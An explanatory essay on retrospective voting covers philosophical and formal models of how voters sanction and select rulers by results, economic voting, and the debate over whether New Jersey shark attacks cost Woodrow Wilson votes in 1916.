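# Judging rulers by results when the risk is a rare, irreversible or unseen catastrophe

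## What it means to judge rulers by results

Retrospective voting is voting for or against incumbents, the people or parties in office, according to how things went while they held office. A voter who turns out a government after a recession, or keeps one after several good years, is voting retrospectively and doesn't need to read either party's programme to do so. Political scientists contrast this with prospective voting, in which people compare what the candidates promise to do next.

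Many defences of democracy rely on judging rulers by results, because citizens seem to need so little knowledge to do it. They only need to know whether things went well, not how to run an economy or a hospital. This defence is most convincing when results are frequent and plain, and weaker when the danger is a catastrophe that may happen once or never, such as a reactor meltdown, an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over advanced AI. There may then be no result to judge, or no later election at which to judge it.

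### The lay competence objection

Judging rulers by results owes much of its appeal to an old complaint about democracy, the lay competence objection, which holds that ordinary citizens know too little to decide technical questions well. Aristotle set it out in *Politics* with examples from the crafts. A physician ought to answer to other physicians, people who know geometry will choose the right geometrician, and people who can steer will choose the right pilot. By the same reasoning, ordinary citizens should neither elect magistrates nor hold them to account.

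Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, restates the objection for the present-day United States. Voters lack the time, resources and motivation to acquire political information, so they cannot tell how well officials are serving them. Officials are then neither punished for failing their constituents nor rewarded for serving them. Ross grants that shortcuts such as party labels and newspaper endorsements once made up for much of the missing knowledge, but thinks that polarisation has turned them into markers of identity. This version of the objection goes further than Aristotle's examples from medicine and navigation because, if Ross is right, citizens are poor judges not only of policy but also of how it has affected them.

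Economists' explanation for this ignorance goes back to Anthony Downs's work in the 1950s. Suppose that one vote has a one in a million chance of deciding an election, and that better government would be worth 1,000 dollars to the voter. Learning about policy is then worth at most a tenth of a cent as a way of getting better government, and an evening's reading takes time worth more than that. *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (Christiano 2019) presents this reasoning along with surveys that seem to confirm it, in which between 30 and 60 per cent of people get basic questions about politics wrong.

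Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher at the University of Arizona, accepts the survey figures but rejects the conclusion. If the economic reasoning fully explained political ignorance, educated and affluent people would know as little about politics as everyone else, since their single votes count for just as little. In fact they know more. Groups that gain the right to vote also tend to have their interests better served afterwards. Christiano points out that people do just as badly when interviewers ask them what is in their food or how their machines work, yet they eat and drive without much trouble because they rely on others who do know. One might add that people also find out when something is wrong, as when someone with no idea how a refrigerator works can tell that the milk has gone sour.

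### Goals for citizens, means for experts

Christiano's own answer to the objection, in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), is a division of labour in which citizens choose their society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and everyone else in the political system, from legislators to scientists, works faithfully towards those aims. This puts citizens in the "driver's seat" and still leaves them time for work and family. For example, a town's residents can decide how much they are willing to pay for cleaner water and whether gardens or swimming pools should get less water in a dry year, while engineers decide where to put the pumps.

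Christiano argues that experts should not choose the aims as well, because a society with deep moral disagreement has no public standard for ranking people's wisdom about values. Any official ranking would therefore look to those at the bottom like a way of giving their interests less weight. He does not claim that everyone is equally wise about values. Technical knowledge is different because people agree far more about who has it.

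In its original form, this answer meant that citizens could choose the aims and never learn whether experts had pursued them. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of epistemic labor in democracy*, objected that a merely reliable system requires blind trust from the people who live under it. Christiano conceded that citizens need some reasonable confidence that the system is pursuing their aims, and some way to respond when that confidence fails. Four years later Christiano called the choice-of-aims model "incomplete" for this reason, and also because people rethink their aims when they see the results. For example, a town that voted for low water bills may change its mind after its water runs brown all summer.

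Christiano supplies the confidence indirectly. Prijić-Samaržija lists four mechanisms that keep experts honest. Citizens can trust experts who share their background and outlook (solidarity). People with partly overlapping expertise can check one another's work. Experts attached to rival parties look for the evidence that their opponents ignore. Experts who turn out to be careless or unfaithful lose their standing. Citizens then need only notice the "alarm bells" that other experts set off when a party relies on bad work, without having to follow the science themselves.

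This helps, but Christiano acknowledges its limits. Citizens will have a sense of when the relevant experts would consider a view seriously deficient, but they cannot settle many of the disagreements among those experts. A whole profession can also be wrong, and then citizens get no warning. This kind of confidence also depends on empirical knowledge, which Christiano notes some citizens have much more of than others, so the problem Downs raised returns indirectly. The division of labour still lacks a check that does not depend on the experts.

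### Results as the missing check

The usual candidate for that check is the outcome itself. Aristotle used it against the argument from the crafts, replying that people can judge the products of some arts without possessing the art. The master of a house judges it better than the builder does, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter does, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook does. Aristotle also answered that the many may judge well together even where each judges badly alone, but the remark about the house matters here because it would hold for a single citizen. It covers only arts whose products the user can assess by using them.

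The American philosopher John Dewey made the same point with the example of a shoe. The wearer knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. The example keeps Christiano's division between goals and means and adds what was missing, feedback from the user. But a voter who can tell that something is wrong may still have no idea which candidate would fix it. Dewey also thought that citizens need more than feeling to judge public affairs, where secrecy and propaganda often keep them from the facts they need.

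Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought the main use of elections was to remove governments. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he argued that political theory since Plato had asked who should rule, when it ought to have asked how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He wrote that election day should be a "Day of Judgment" on the government's record. He accepted that voters often misjudge, but thought that living through a party's time in power gives them at least some qualification to judge it. He defended dismissal by majority vote on the grounds that every known alternative is worse. His earlier essay *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987) adds that a government that voters can throw out has a strong reason to keep them content.

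Political scientists distinguish two reasons for voters to judge rulers by results. One is sanctioning, which uses the threat of removal to make an incumbent work harder or take more care. The other is selection, in which voters use past results to work out which candidate is likely to govern better in future. A voter can do either without the other, for example by punishing a lazy mayor as a warning to the next, or by dropping a hard-working one who has turned out to be incapable. Formal models of re-election show that the two purposes can call for different voting rules.

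V. O. Key's *The Responsible Electorate* (1966) is the classic empirical case that real voters behave something like this. Key held that the electorate rewards success and punishes failure. As Econlib (2010) summarises the argument, many citizens are "standpatters" who vote for their party whatever happens, but the "switchers" who change sides are more numerous than people suppose and decide elections. Key found that most switchers moved in a direction that fitted their opinions, a result that the Washington Examiner's *Voters Aren't Stupid* cites in the public's defence. This finding falls short of showing that voters reward success and punish failure, because a voter whose opinions match the vote may still be mistaken about how the government performed, or may have taken to a candidate first and picked up the matching opinions later.

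Key also saw that an election result shows little about its causes. In a passage reprinted by the Alabama Political Reporter (2012), he observed that the returns show only that the winner attracted a majority, and that "the voice of the people is but an echo" of what candidates put before them. A mayor who loses after a bad year for the water supply cannot tell from the ballots whether the water problems caused the defeat.

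Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) gave the theory much of its modern form. Fiorina argued that citizens can tell whether incumbents have done well by looking at changes in their own welfare, without studying policy, and that party loyalty is largely a running tally of such judgements. If that is right, some of Key's standpatters are also judging by results, but over decades instead of a single term.

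In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson emphasizes learning over reward and punishment. Drawing on Dewey, she treats policies as experiments. A society learns through elections, free discussion and dissent that an experiment has gone badly, and then tries something else. The relevant experiences are spread among people in different positions, so it matters who gets to report them. Anderson's example is community forestry groups in South Asia, which learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation.

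### Five conditions

These writers want different things from an election, but they all assume a lot about the results. Judging rulers by results requires five conditions: the outcome citizens care about occurs, citizens notice it, they can trace it to the ruler, all this happens before they vote, and their vote can still punish the ruler or correct the harm.

An ordinary case easily meets all five conditions. Suppose a town council cuts the maintenance budget for its pumping station to hold down bills. A year later the pump fails and the taps run dry for four days. Every household notices, and the local newspaper prints the engineer's warning that the council had ignored. That spring the council's majority loses its seats, and the new members replace the pump. Voters could judge the council without knowing anything about pumps. Later sections test the same conditions on dangers that are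 rarer, harder to see or impossible to undo, but small changes to this example are enough to make each condition fail.

Residents can judge a council by an outcome only if that outcome occurs. Running water is a favourable example because residents see the result every day, and by polling day each household has more than a thousand mornings to go on. The town may also own a reserve pump that it would need only in a great fire. Until there is such a fire, residents see no difference between a council that maintains the pump and one that lets it rust.

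Citizens can easily notice that a tap is dry, but they can't taste or smell lead in the water. The damage to children appears years later as trouble at school, which parents can attribute to many other causes. The householder who, in Aristotle's example, judges a house better than its builder can notice a leaking roof but not asbestos in the ceiling. When citizens can't see, taste or smell a result, they need laboratory tests to learn what it was, so they again rely on experts, though for a measurement rather than a policy.

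Tracing an outcome to a ruler requires judging what would have happened if the ruler had acted differently. If a drought emptied the reservoir, the taps might have run dry under any council, or a more careful one might have dug a second well in time. Voters who skip this step engage in blind retrospection, punishing or rewarding incumbents for events that the incumbents did not cause and could not have softened. Achen and Bartels (2004) argue in *Blind Retrospection* that voters do this regularly, after droughts, floods and even shark attacks. Shared power makes outcomes harder to trace. In coalition governments, according to Der Spiegel, no party is fully responsible, and people gradually get used to blaming none of them. Popper's remedy was a two-party system, but that would do little for a town where the council, a private water company and a national regulator share responsibility for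 the water supply.

Judging rulers by results can fail even when everyone eventually learns the truth, because the results may come after the rulers responsible have left office. Water mains last for decades, so a council that serves for a few years can put off replacing them and leave office with thanks for its low bills. When a main bursts, its successors have to deal with it. This is worse than voters learning nothing, because they have rewarded the neglect and are about to punish somebody else for it.

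The last condition contains an "or" because voters can sometimes punish a ruler without being able to correct the harm, or correct the harm without being able to punish the ruler. A mayor who is retiring anyway has little to fear from the voters, but they can still elect someone who will repair the pump. After lead poisoning, the town can throw out the council responsible, but no new council can give the children back what they have lost. Neither punishment nor correction is possible if the harm also puts an end to elections. Popper's case for democracy depends on this condition. Popper asked how to avoid situations in which a bad ruler causes too much harm, and answered that a majority should be able to vote the ruler out. Dismissal prevents the ruler from doing more harm but doesn't undo the harm already done, so this answer assumes that a society can survive the worst that a government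 might do in a single term.

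## Choosing a rule for re-electing or removing a ruler

Voters who judge rulers by results must still decide how strict to be. They could dismiss any government that presides over a recession, or forgive one bad year after several good ones. The best rule depends on what they want the vote to do. James Madison described two uses in *Federalist* 57, quoted in the lecture slides *Influence over Elected Officials* (2019). He wrote that a constitution should obtain wise and virtuous rulers, which is selection, and then take precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office, which, as far as elections can do this, is sanctioning.

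### Paying for effort with re-election

The formal theory of sanctioning starts with Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973). In this model, the politician wants to spend more public money than the voters would like, because overpaid contractors return part of the overpayment as campaign contributions, lecture fees or promises of a job. Barro calls these gains political income. The voters, who all want the same level of spending, announce a limit. On election day they check the spending and re-elect the politician only if it is within the limit. The politician can either keep to the limit and stay in office, or spend freely, collect the largest political income available and lose the election.

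Suppose a politician can extract at most 100 in a term, earns the same official salary as in private life, and wants one more term after this one. Voters can't threaten to deny re-election in that last term, so the politician will take the full 100. If income a term away is worth 80 per cent as much as income now, re-election is worth 80 today. The voters can therefore make the politician give up almost 80 in the current term, but must let the politician take the other 20. If they allow less than that, the politician will take the full 100 now and give up re-election.

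Longer terms weaken this control because they delay the reward for good behaviour. If a ruler values next term's income at only 60 per cent of this term's, voters must let the ruler take 40 per cent of the most that could be taken. A higher official salary strengthens control because a defeated ruler loses more, so Barro concludes that voters generally benefit from paying more than is needed to attract candidates.

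The prospect of re-election can't discipline a politician in the last term, which is a serious weakness. Barro suggests that parties partly make up for it by finding appointments for former officeholders who behaved well. Without something like this, the problem can spread to earlier terms, as Ferejohn pointed out in *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986). Voters who know that a politician will be uncontrollable in the last term won't grant that term. The term before it then becomes the last, and voters have the same reason not to grant that one.

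Barro's voters can at least see what the politician does. Usually they see only what comes of it. A town can't watch its mayor read the engineers' reports, but it can tell whether the taps run. Suppose, then, that each term ends in either a good or a bad result, and that the voters announce that they will keep the mayor after a good one and remove the mayor after a bad one. Let qH be the chance of a good result if the mayor works hard and qL the chance if the mayor does not. V is what keeping office is worth to the mayor, and c is the cost of the work, in the same units. A mayor who works can expect qH × V − c, and one who idles can expect qL × V. Work pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

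(qH − qL) × V ≥ c.

With qH = 0.8, qL = 0.5, V = 10 and c = 2, effort raises the mayor's chance of staying by 0.3. That increase is worth 3 to the mayor, more than the 2 lost through effort, so the mayor works.

The condition depends on how much effort raises the chance of a good result, and good results can be common even without effort. Suppose the climate turns wetter and even an idle mayor has a 65 per cent chance of a good result. Effort then adds only 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is too little to outweigh the burden of working. The mayor stops working even though the wetter climate favours the town's water supply. Rare catastrophes also make the condition harder to meet, because care may hardly change the chance of getting through a single term safely.

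Even when the rule works, it removes some good mayors for bad luck. In the original example, the town dismisses one in five hard-working mayors and would keep half of the idle ones. Voters can't spare the unlucky mayors because they don't know which ones they are, and if they forgave every bad result, no mayor would have a reason to work.

### How high to set the standard

Most results come in degrees, so voters must also decide how good is good enough. Ferejohn, a political scientist, made this choice central to the theory. In the model, the voter first announces a standard. The officeholder then learns how favourable conditions are, which the voter never does, and chooses how much effort to put in. The result is effort multiplied by conditions. The voter keeps the officeholder if the result meets the standard and otherwise replaces them. Promises play no part, since nothing binds a candidate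 to keep them.

An officeholder in this position never does more than the standard requires. In good conditions a little effort is enough to meet it, and in bad conditions the officeholder makes no effort and accepts defeat. A low standard therefore usually produces a poor result, while a high one produces a good result only rarely.

Ferejohn analyzes a simple case in which conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and each unit of effort reduces the officeholder's payoff by one unit. If keeping office is worth 0.8 and the voter sets a standard of 0.2, the officeholder tries whenever conditions are 0.25 or better. The voter then gets 0.2 in three terms out of four, an average of 0.15. The officeholder meets a standard of 0.6 in only one term out of four, which also gives an average of 0.15. The best standard is 0.4, which the officeholder meets half the time, for an average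 of 0.2. Even with this standard, the officeholder makes no effort in half of all terms and loses office at the end of them.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment on *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a flaw in this solution. Ferejohn had the voter apply the same standard in every term, but the voter does better by starting strict and growing more lenient. The prospect of easier terms later makes office worth more to the ruler now, so the voter can demand more effort in return.

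The number of parties also matters. Popper favoured two-party systems because voters can see whom to blame. In Ferejohn's model, having only two parties weakens voters' control, since a party that loses office can expect to return as soon as its rival fails. A small party competing with many others has more to fear from defeat because it may never return. These arguments are compatible, since Popper's is about whether voters can tell who is responsible and Ferejohn's is about how much those responsible fear losing office. Ferejohn adds that voters can restore some of that fear by holding individual politicians responsible and never re-electing anyone who governed through a bad period.

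All this assumes that voters want the same thing. Suppose instead that a town has three districts, each judging the mayor by how many miles of its own roads are repaired, and that the mayor needs only two districts to win re-election. If two districts demand five miles each and the third demands six, the mayor serves the first two and ignores the third, which would have done better to ask for four. Each district therefore has a reason to undercut the others, and Ferejohn shows that their demands fall to zero, leaving the mayor free to do nothing. Voters regain control if they agree to judge the mayor by a total, such as the miles repaired across the town, rather than by their own share.

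Whether people vote this way is uncertain. Surveys have usually found that voters attend more to the national economy than to their own finances. *Digging into the Pocketbook* (Healy, Persson and Snowberg, 2017) checked this by matching personal income records to an election survey. According to *Processing macroeconomic signals* (Christensen, Persson and Schwenk, 2025), the records show that people's own finances matter just as much as the national economy. *You and whose economy?* (Dausgaard, 2026) found in experiments that voters respond more strongly to news about their own group's economy than to national news, especially when the two diverge. It concludes that incumbents can gain support by favouring pivotal groups over national growth. This is a milder version of what Ferejohn's mayor does to the three districts.

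### Picking the better candidate

Ferejohn assumed that all politicians have the same abilities and motives, so a voter has no reason to prefer one to another except to reward or punish. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, asks what happens when some politicians are better than others. Voters who care about the future then use past results to work out whom they want next.

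Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how much voters should learn from one result. Suppose that half of new mayors are competent, and that competent mayors get a good result in 80 per cent of terms and incompetent ones in 40 per cent. Of 100 new mayors, 40 of the 50 competent ones will have a good first term, and so will 20 of the 50 incompetent ones. Two-thirds of the mayors with a good first term (40 of 60) are therefore competent, compared with one-quarter of those with a bad one (10 of 40).

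The same calculation is quicker with odds. A good result is twice as probable from a competent mayor as from an incompetent one, so its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, is two. Multiplying even odds by two gives odds of two to one, which is again a probability of two-thirds. A bad result has a likelihood ratio of one-third, because competent mayors have bad terms 20 per cent of the time and incompetent ones 60 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to floods and reactor accidents, although the two probabilities are much harder to estimate for them.

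An untried challenger has a 50 per cent chance of being competent, so voters should keep a new mayor after a good first term and replace one after a bad term. They would follow the same rule if they wanted to reward effort. But if incompetent mayors had good terms 75 per cent of the time, a good term would raise the chance that a mayor is competent only from 50 to about 52 per cent. Voters would still benefit from the good term, but it would barely help them decide whether to re-elect the mayor.

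### When the two purposes conflict

The two rules can lead to different decisions once a ruler has a reputation. Suppose that after two good terms, the odds that a mayor is competent are four to one, or 80 per cent. In the third term the mayor neglects the pumping station and the taps run dry. This failure multiplies the odds by one-third, which lowers them to four to three, or about 57 per cent. The challenger's chance of being competent is still 50 per cent, so voters who want the best mayor for the next term will keep the one they have.

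The mayor can also do this calculation, and knows that the voters will re-elect them whatever the result. Effort therefore adds nothing to the mayor's chance of staying in office, and the condition for effort fails however much the mayor values the job. A firm threat to dismiss any mayor under whom the taps ran dry would have protected the voters better. But on election day, carrying out the threat would mean replacing a mayor who is probably competent with an unknown candidate, and the mayor knows that the voters won't do it.

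Ferejohn's threats avoid this problem only because the candidates are identical, so voters lose nothing by dismissing one. Fearon showed that this exception is very narrow. As Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita restate his result in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014), a rational voter considers only the future as long as the past contains even a tiny amount of information about it. Any small difference in expected quality then decides the vote, and punishment can at most break ties.

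In Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's models, voters would like to commit in advance to a rule that balances good incentives against good selection, but once the term is over they have no reason to stick to it. Some irrationality can substitute for this commitment, and at least a little of it typically leaves voters better off. Voters who hold a grudge over dry taps will sometimes remove a good mayor, but they also give mayors more reason to maintain the pumps.

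The conflict between punishing past neglect and choosing the best future ruler is sharpest when effort and ability are separate. It largely disappears if rulers differ mainly in whether they are conscientious by nature or idle unless threatened. Neglect is then evidence of bad character, so a voter who dismisses an idle mayor both punishes the neglect and makes a better future ruler more likely.

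Some evidence from American governors suggests that elections can both sanction rulers and select able ones. Growth is higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs are lower, under governors who can run again than under those barred by term limits. This suggests sanctioning, since only the first group faces the threat of being voted out. The same measures are also better under re-elected governors than under first-term ones, as expected if voters remove less able governors. Voters therefore seem to get some of each benefit, though no single voting rule can maximize both.

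### Judging by the economy

The economy should be an easy case for judging by results. Shoppers see prices every week, workers know whether they have a job, and governments publish figures several times a year. In *Economic matters*, Okolikj and Lewis-Beck (2025) found that the economy's effect on votes in European Parliament elections has stayed stable through the Great Recession and Brexit, and that the effect of people's economic perceptions was comparable with those of party identification and left-right ideology.

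Economic opinions and votes could be correlated because people who already dislike the government describe the economy as bad. Experiments help to rule this out. Days before the 2024 US presidential election, Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg (2025), in *Inflation and Incumbent Support*, prompted some people in a national survey to think about inflation. This reduced support for the incumbent Democratic Party, most of all among independents and Democrats.

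Voters also seem to distinguish between kinds of economic news. Christensen and colleagues gave people in Germany, Sweden and the United States information about growth, unemployment, inflation and the stock market, varying each one separately. All four affected how people intended to vote, and inflation had the largest effect on how they viewed the national economy and their own finances. In *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?*, Riaño and Trebbi (2026) compared US counties and found that falling real wages (pay adjusted for prices) predicted Republican gains better than inflation did. Inflation kept some separate link with presidential votes, but voters who react to real wages are judging something closer to their welfare than the price level alone.

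The main weakness is timing. Election results in the United States follow the economy of the election year much more closely than growth over the whole term. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that voters don't mean to judge this way. When asked how they assess a president's economic record, people said they gave roughly equal weight to all four years, with slightly more for the recent ones.

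Healy and Lenz then ran more than two dozen studies. Many showed people graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and asked them to judge the president. Lenz describes the results in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (2014). People want to know total growth, but the news mostly reports recent changes, so they judge by those instead without noticing the switch. Psychologists have found the same habit in patients, who remember a colonoscopy as less painful if the doctor adds a period of milder pain at the end. When the researchers supplied total growth over the term, people stopped giving the last year extra weight.

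The bias matters because the state of the business cycle in any given year is mostly chance. Lenz suggests that if the financial crisis had struck in 2009 instead of 2008, John McCain might well have beaten Barack Obama. The bias also distorts incentives. If only the fourth year counts, good work in the first three hardly changes the chance of re-election, so the effort condition fails for most of the term, and a president has a strong incentive to produce a boom in the final year. Before the 1972 election, Richard Nixon pressed the head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for an expansionary policy. Nixon won by a landslide, and the policy was later blamed for the high inflation that followed.

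Voters may not give the last year the most weight everywhere. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined 595 elections in 70 countries and found that voters respond to both the election year and the best year of the term, but more to the best year. Christensen and colleagues note that, in the study using income records, voters weighed the government's whole term. That fits Healy and Lenz's explanation, since people know what they earned in earlier years without having to find it in the news. The bias then seems to come more from how voters get their information than from a fixed defect in voters, and governments and newspapers could reduce it cheaply by reporting totals for the whole term.

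### The objection from ignorance

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero thinks that better reporting would not fix elections. In *Against Elections* (2014), he argues that voters can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing and whether it is good for voters, and that on most issues they know neither. Powerful interests do know, he says, and can capture officials with little fear that the public will notice. Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with assemblies of randomly selected citizens, each working on one policy area and hearing from experts.

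Ross agrees with the diagnosis, citing as evidence that American officials win re-election at historically high rates while failing to respond to what most people want. Ross proposes keeping elections and giving voters the knowledge they lack. Well-regulated AI language models could explain to each citizen how an official's decisions affect that citizen's life. Even if few citizens asked for these explanations, officials might behave better for fear that a challenger or journalist would ask.

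One reply is that voters can sanction a ruler with much less knowledge than Guerrero demands. The voter in Ferejohn's model knows nothing about policy and never sees what the officeholder does, but still gets some effort from the officeholder by judging the result against a standard. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita also argue that more knowledge does not always help. They argue that critics of voters wrongly assume politicians would behave the same way if voters were better informed.

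In their main model, some politicians share the voters' aims and others, whom they call extremists, do not. Uninformed voters see only how well they are faring, which depends on luck as well as policy. An extremist who wants to stay in office then compromises, because each step towards what voters want improves the chance of re-election. If voters learn exactly which policy the politician chose, compromise stops working, because even a small departure from their wishes exposes the extremist. The extremist must then either conform completely or give up on re-election and do as they please. If office is valuable enough, extremists conform and policy improves for now, but voters can no longer tell whom they are re-electing. If it isn't, policy gets worse at once, but voters find out whom to remove. Knowledge can therefore leave voters better or worse off overall, which matters for both Ross's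 remedy and Guerrero's complaint.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita conclude only that evidence about what voters know, such as poor survey answers, cannot by itself show whether elections work. They do not recommend ignorance. Their argument does not settle Guerrero's objection, because the voters in their model always observe how well they are faring. The evidence on prices and wages suggests that real voters can often do this for the economy. Where they can't, as with lead in the water, the argument does not apply. Guerrero could also answer that people who notice rising prices still need to know whether the government had anything to do with them.

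## Separating performance from luck

Before voters blame a finance minister for rising prices, they have to allow for luck, such as a foreign war that closed a shipping route. One way is to compare their country's inflation with its neighbours'. Judging the minister without allowing for luck is called blind retrospection.

How much harm this does depends on how often luck decides elections. In the earlier example, hard work raised a mayor's chance of staying in office by 0.3, which was worth 3 to the mayor and outweighed the burden of the work, which was 2. Suppose chance events settle one election in five, regardless of what has happened to the taps. Hard work then raises the mayor's chance by only 0.24, which is worth 2.4, so the mayor still works hard. The mayor stops only when chance events settle more than one election in three. Elections can therefore still give mayors a reason to work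 hard when the bias in voters is small.

Economic records are a poor place to measure the bias because skill and luck are hard to tell apart in them. Researchers have instead studied how voters respond to events that no incumbent could have caused, such as droughts and lost football games. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) argues that rational voters may respond to chance events too, so a response does not prove that voters are irrational. But most of the dispute has been about whether voters respond at all.

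### The New Jersey shark attacks

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in two New Jersey counties, two at ocean beaches and two in a river. Most scientists had believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, so the deaths made news around the world. In the second week of July, resorts along the Jersey Shore reported that 75 per cent of their rooms were empty. A local congressman asked for $5,000 to exterminate the sharks, and some people blamed President Woodrow Wilson, who was up for re-election that November, for not solving the problem.

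Achen and Bartels compared Wilson's share of the vote in each county with his share in 1912. They treated the four counties that lived off beach tourism as affected by the attacks. They adjusted separately for counties around Newark and Jersey City, where Democratic party machines (organisations that traded jobs and favours for votes) had turned against Wilson. They left out Essex County because its party boss had already been fighting Wilson in 1912, which made that year a bad baseline. Among the remaining 20 counties, Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the beach counties than his 1912 vote would predict. Within Ocean County, they also found a gap of almost 13 points between beach towns and towns just inland.

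The finding that New Jersey voters punished the president for shark attacks in 1916 became standard evidence against voters' judgment, because it suggested that they might punish anyone for anything. Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, counted more than 400 citations of it, in fields from climate science to philosophy. They then collected every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States from 1872 to 2012, 97 in all, and compared the vote in the affected counties with the vote elsewhere in the same state. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote for the president's party by 0.5 points, less than a sixth of the New Jersey figure and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they looked only at attacks in election years when the president was seeking another term, as in 1916, they estimated that the president's party gained 0.9 points,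 which was also within the range of chance.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks generally influence elections. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because they ruined a tourist season and people explicitly blamed the president, and doubted that many of the other 96 attacks met either condition. They also objected that their critics were counting the wrong thing, because even if very few irrelevant events move votes, those few could still decide a large share of elections.

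The second point is a good reason to look beyond sharks. The first protects the New Jersey result from the nationwide comparison, but it also makes the result less remarkable. In their rejoinder, which the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water*, Fowler and Hall note that both sides now agree that voters ignored about 99 per cent of recorded shark attacks. The remaining claim is that hotel keepers and shop owners lost a summer's income and held the president responsible. They may have been wrong to do so, but the mistake would be like blaming a president for a recession that began abroad.

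### How chance can look like an effect

Even the narrower claim depends on comparing 20 counties and on deciding which counties the sharks affected, whether to allow for party machines, which counties had machines, and which counties to leave out. Fowler and Hall tried all 396 combinations of the choices they considered defensible, and in 91 per cent of them Wilson's loss was smaller than the published figure. The loss fell to 2.8 points when they counted only the two counties where people had died as affected, and to 2.1 when they counted every coastal county.

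Some estimates normally shrink when other people redo an analysis, though the changes are seldom this lopsided. Brodeur and colleagues re-analysed a large body of work in economics and political science and found that 52 per cent of the new estimates were smaller than the originals, about what one would expect if errors were equally likely in either direction.

Flexible choices can mislead even an honest researcher. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. That limits the risk of a false positive in a single test, but a researcher who runs ten independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist has a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Even a researcher who runs only one test can be misled if they chose it because it seemed sensible after they saw the data, and different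 data would have made another test seem sensible. Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

The danger is greater when theories make only vague predictions. No account of irrational voting is precise enough to predict whether shark attacks should change votes in the towns where people died, in every beach town, or along the whole coast. A researcher can therefore find an explanation for whichever version gives the clearest result. Fowler and Hall add that a paper reporting no effect of shark attacks on elections would probably never have been published, so nobody knows how many similar tests found no effect.

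Achen and Bartels replied that the 396 combinations were not equally defensible. One version counted Hudson County, a place of docks and warehouses, as part of the beach coast, and another took its list of party machines from the 1960s. They tried several other ways of controlling for immigrant and urban voters, and the estimated loss stayed close to 3 points in almost every one. They are right that a badly specified model doesn't refute a good one, and nearly all the rival county models they criticise still show Wilson losing some support along the shore. But they chose the new models already knowing how the vote had gone. Every version also uses 1912 as the baseline, and that election was unusual because Theodore Roosevelt split the Republican vote.

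The comparison of towns is weaker because, whichever side is right about the records, its result depends too much on one small seaside town, Sea Side Park. Achen and Bartels left it out because they believed it had split in two, but Fowler and Hall checked the boundary records and found that it had not. Including the town cut the gap from almost 13 points to 5.6. Correcting other boundary changes reduced it to between 2.9 and 4.2, and it disappeared when they extended the comparison to all four beach counties. Achen and Bartels maintain that Fowler and Hall misunderstand how these towns ran elections at the time, and that the effect returns once this is corrected.

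Fowler and Hall's strongest evidence came from a placebo test, which applies a method where the supposed cause is absent, as a drug trial gives some patients a sugar pill. If the method still finds an effect, the effects it finds elsewhere may not be real either. Fowler and Hall took 593 state elections with no fatal shark attack in that presidential cycle or the one before, and compared coastal with inland counties in each, much as Achen and Bartels had done for New Jersey. In 32 per cent of these elections, the coast swung in either direction by at least as much as the Jersey Shore had. The swing was statistically significant in 27 per cent of the elections, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected from a sound method.

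Votes in neighbouring counties tend to shift together. A fishing dispute, a naval contract or a popular local senator can move the vote along a whole coast. The usual formula treats four beach counties as four separate pieces of evidence when they may be closer to one, so it overstates how unusual an ordinary swing is.

Likelihood ratios show how much difference this makes. Suppose someone gives the shark theory a 5 per cent chance before seeing any data, and a real effect would certainly produce a swing as large as New Jersey's. If such a swing appeared only 1 per cent of the time without shark attacks, roughly as the original analysis implied, it would be 100 times as probable under the theory, and seeing it would raise the theory's chance to 84 per cent. If it appears 32 per cent of the time without them, it is only about three times as probable under the theory, and seeing it raises the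 theory's chance to 14 per cent. Counting only swings against the president might halve the 32 per cent, but the theory's chance would still be only about 25 per cent.

Achen and Bartels replied that everyone knows the Texas coast differs from inland Texas, and that showing other things influence elections does not show that sharks did not. Gelman thinks this misreads the test, which measures how easily such a swing arises without sharks and was not meant to prove that sharks had no effect. A fairer objection is that Fowler and Hall could not reproduce the local adjustments for all 593 elections, and good adjustments might have removed some of the swings that appeared without sharks. *Beaches or Boarding* (2026) continued the dispute by returning to the attacks and the tourism they damaged. Sharks may have lost Wilson some votes in 1916, but the election returns are weak evidence that they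 did.

### Droughts, floods and oil prices

Besides shark attacks, Achen and Bartels examined droughts and unusually wet spells across the United States throughout the twentieth century, because such weather hurts many people, especially in farming areas, and no president controls it. The effect varied a good deal between elections, but incumbents usually lost votes after droughts or wet spells. For the 2000 election, they estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore, the incumbent party's candidate, because their states had been too dry or too wet. That would be almost 3 per cent of everyone who voted, in an election decided by a few hundred votes in Florida.

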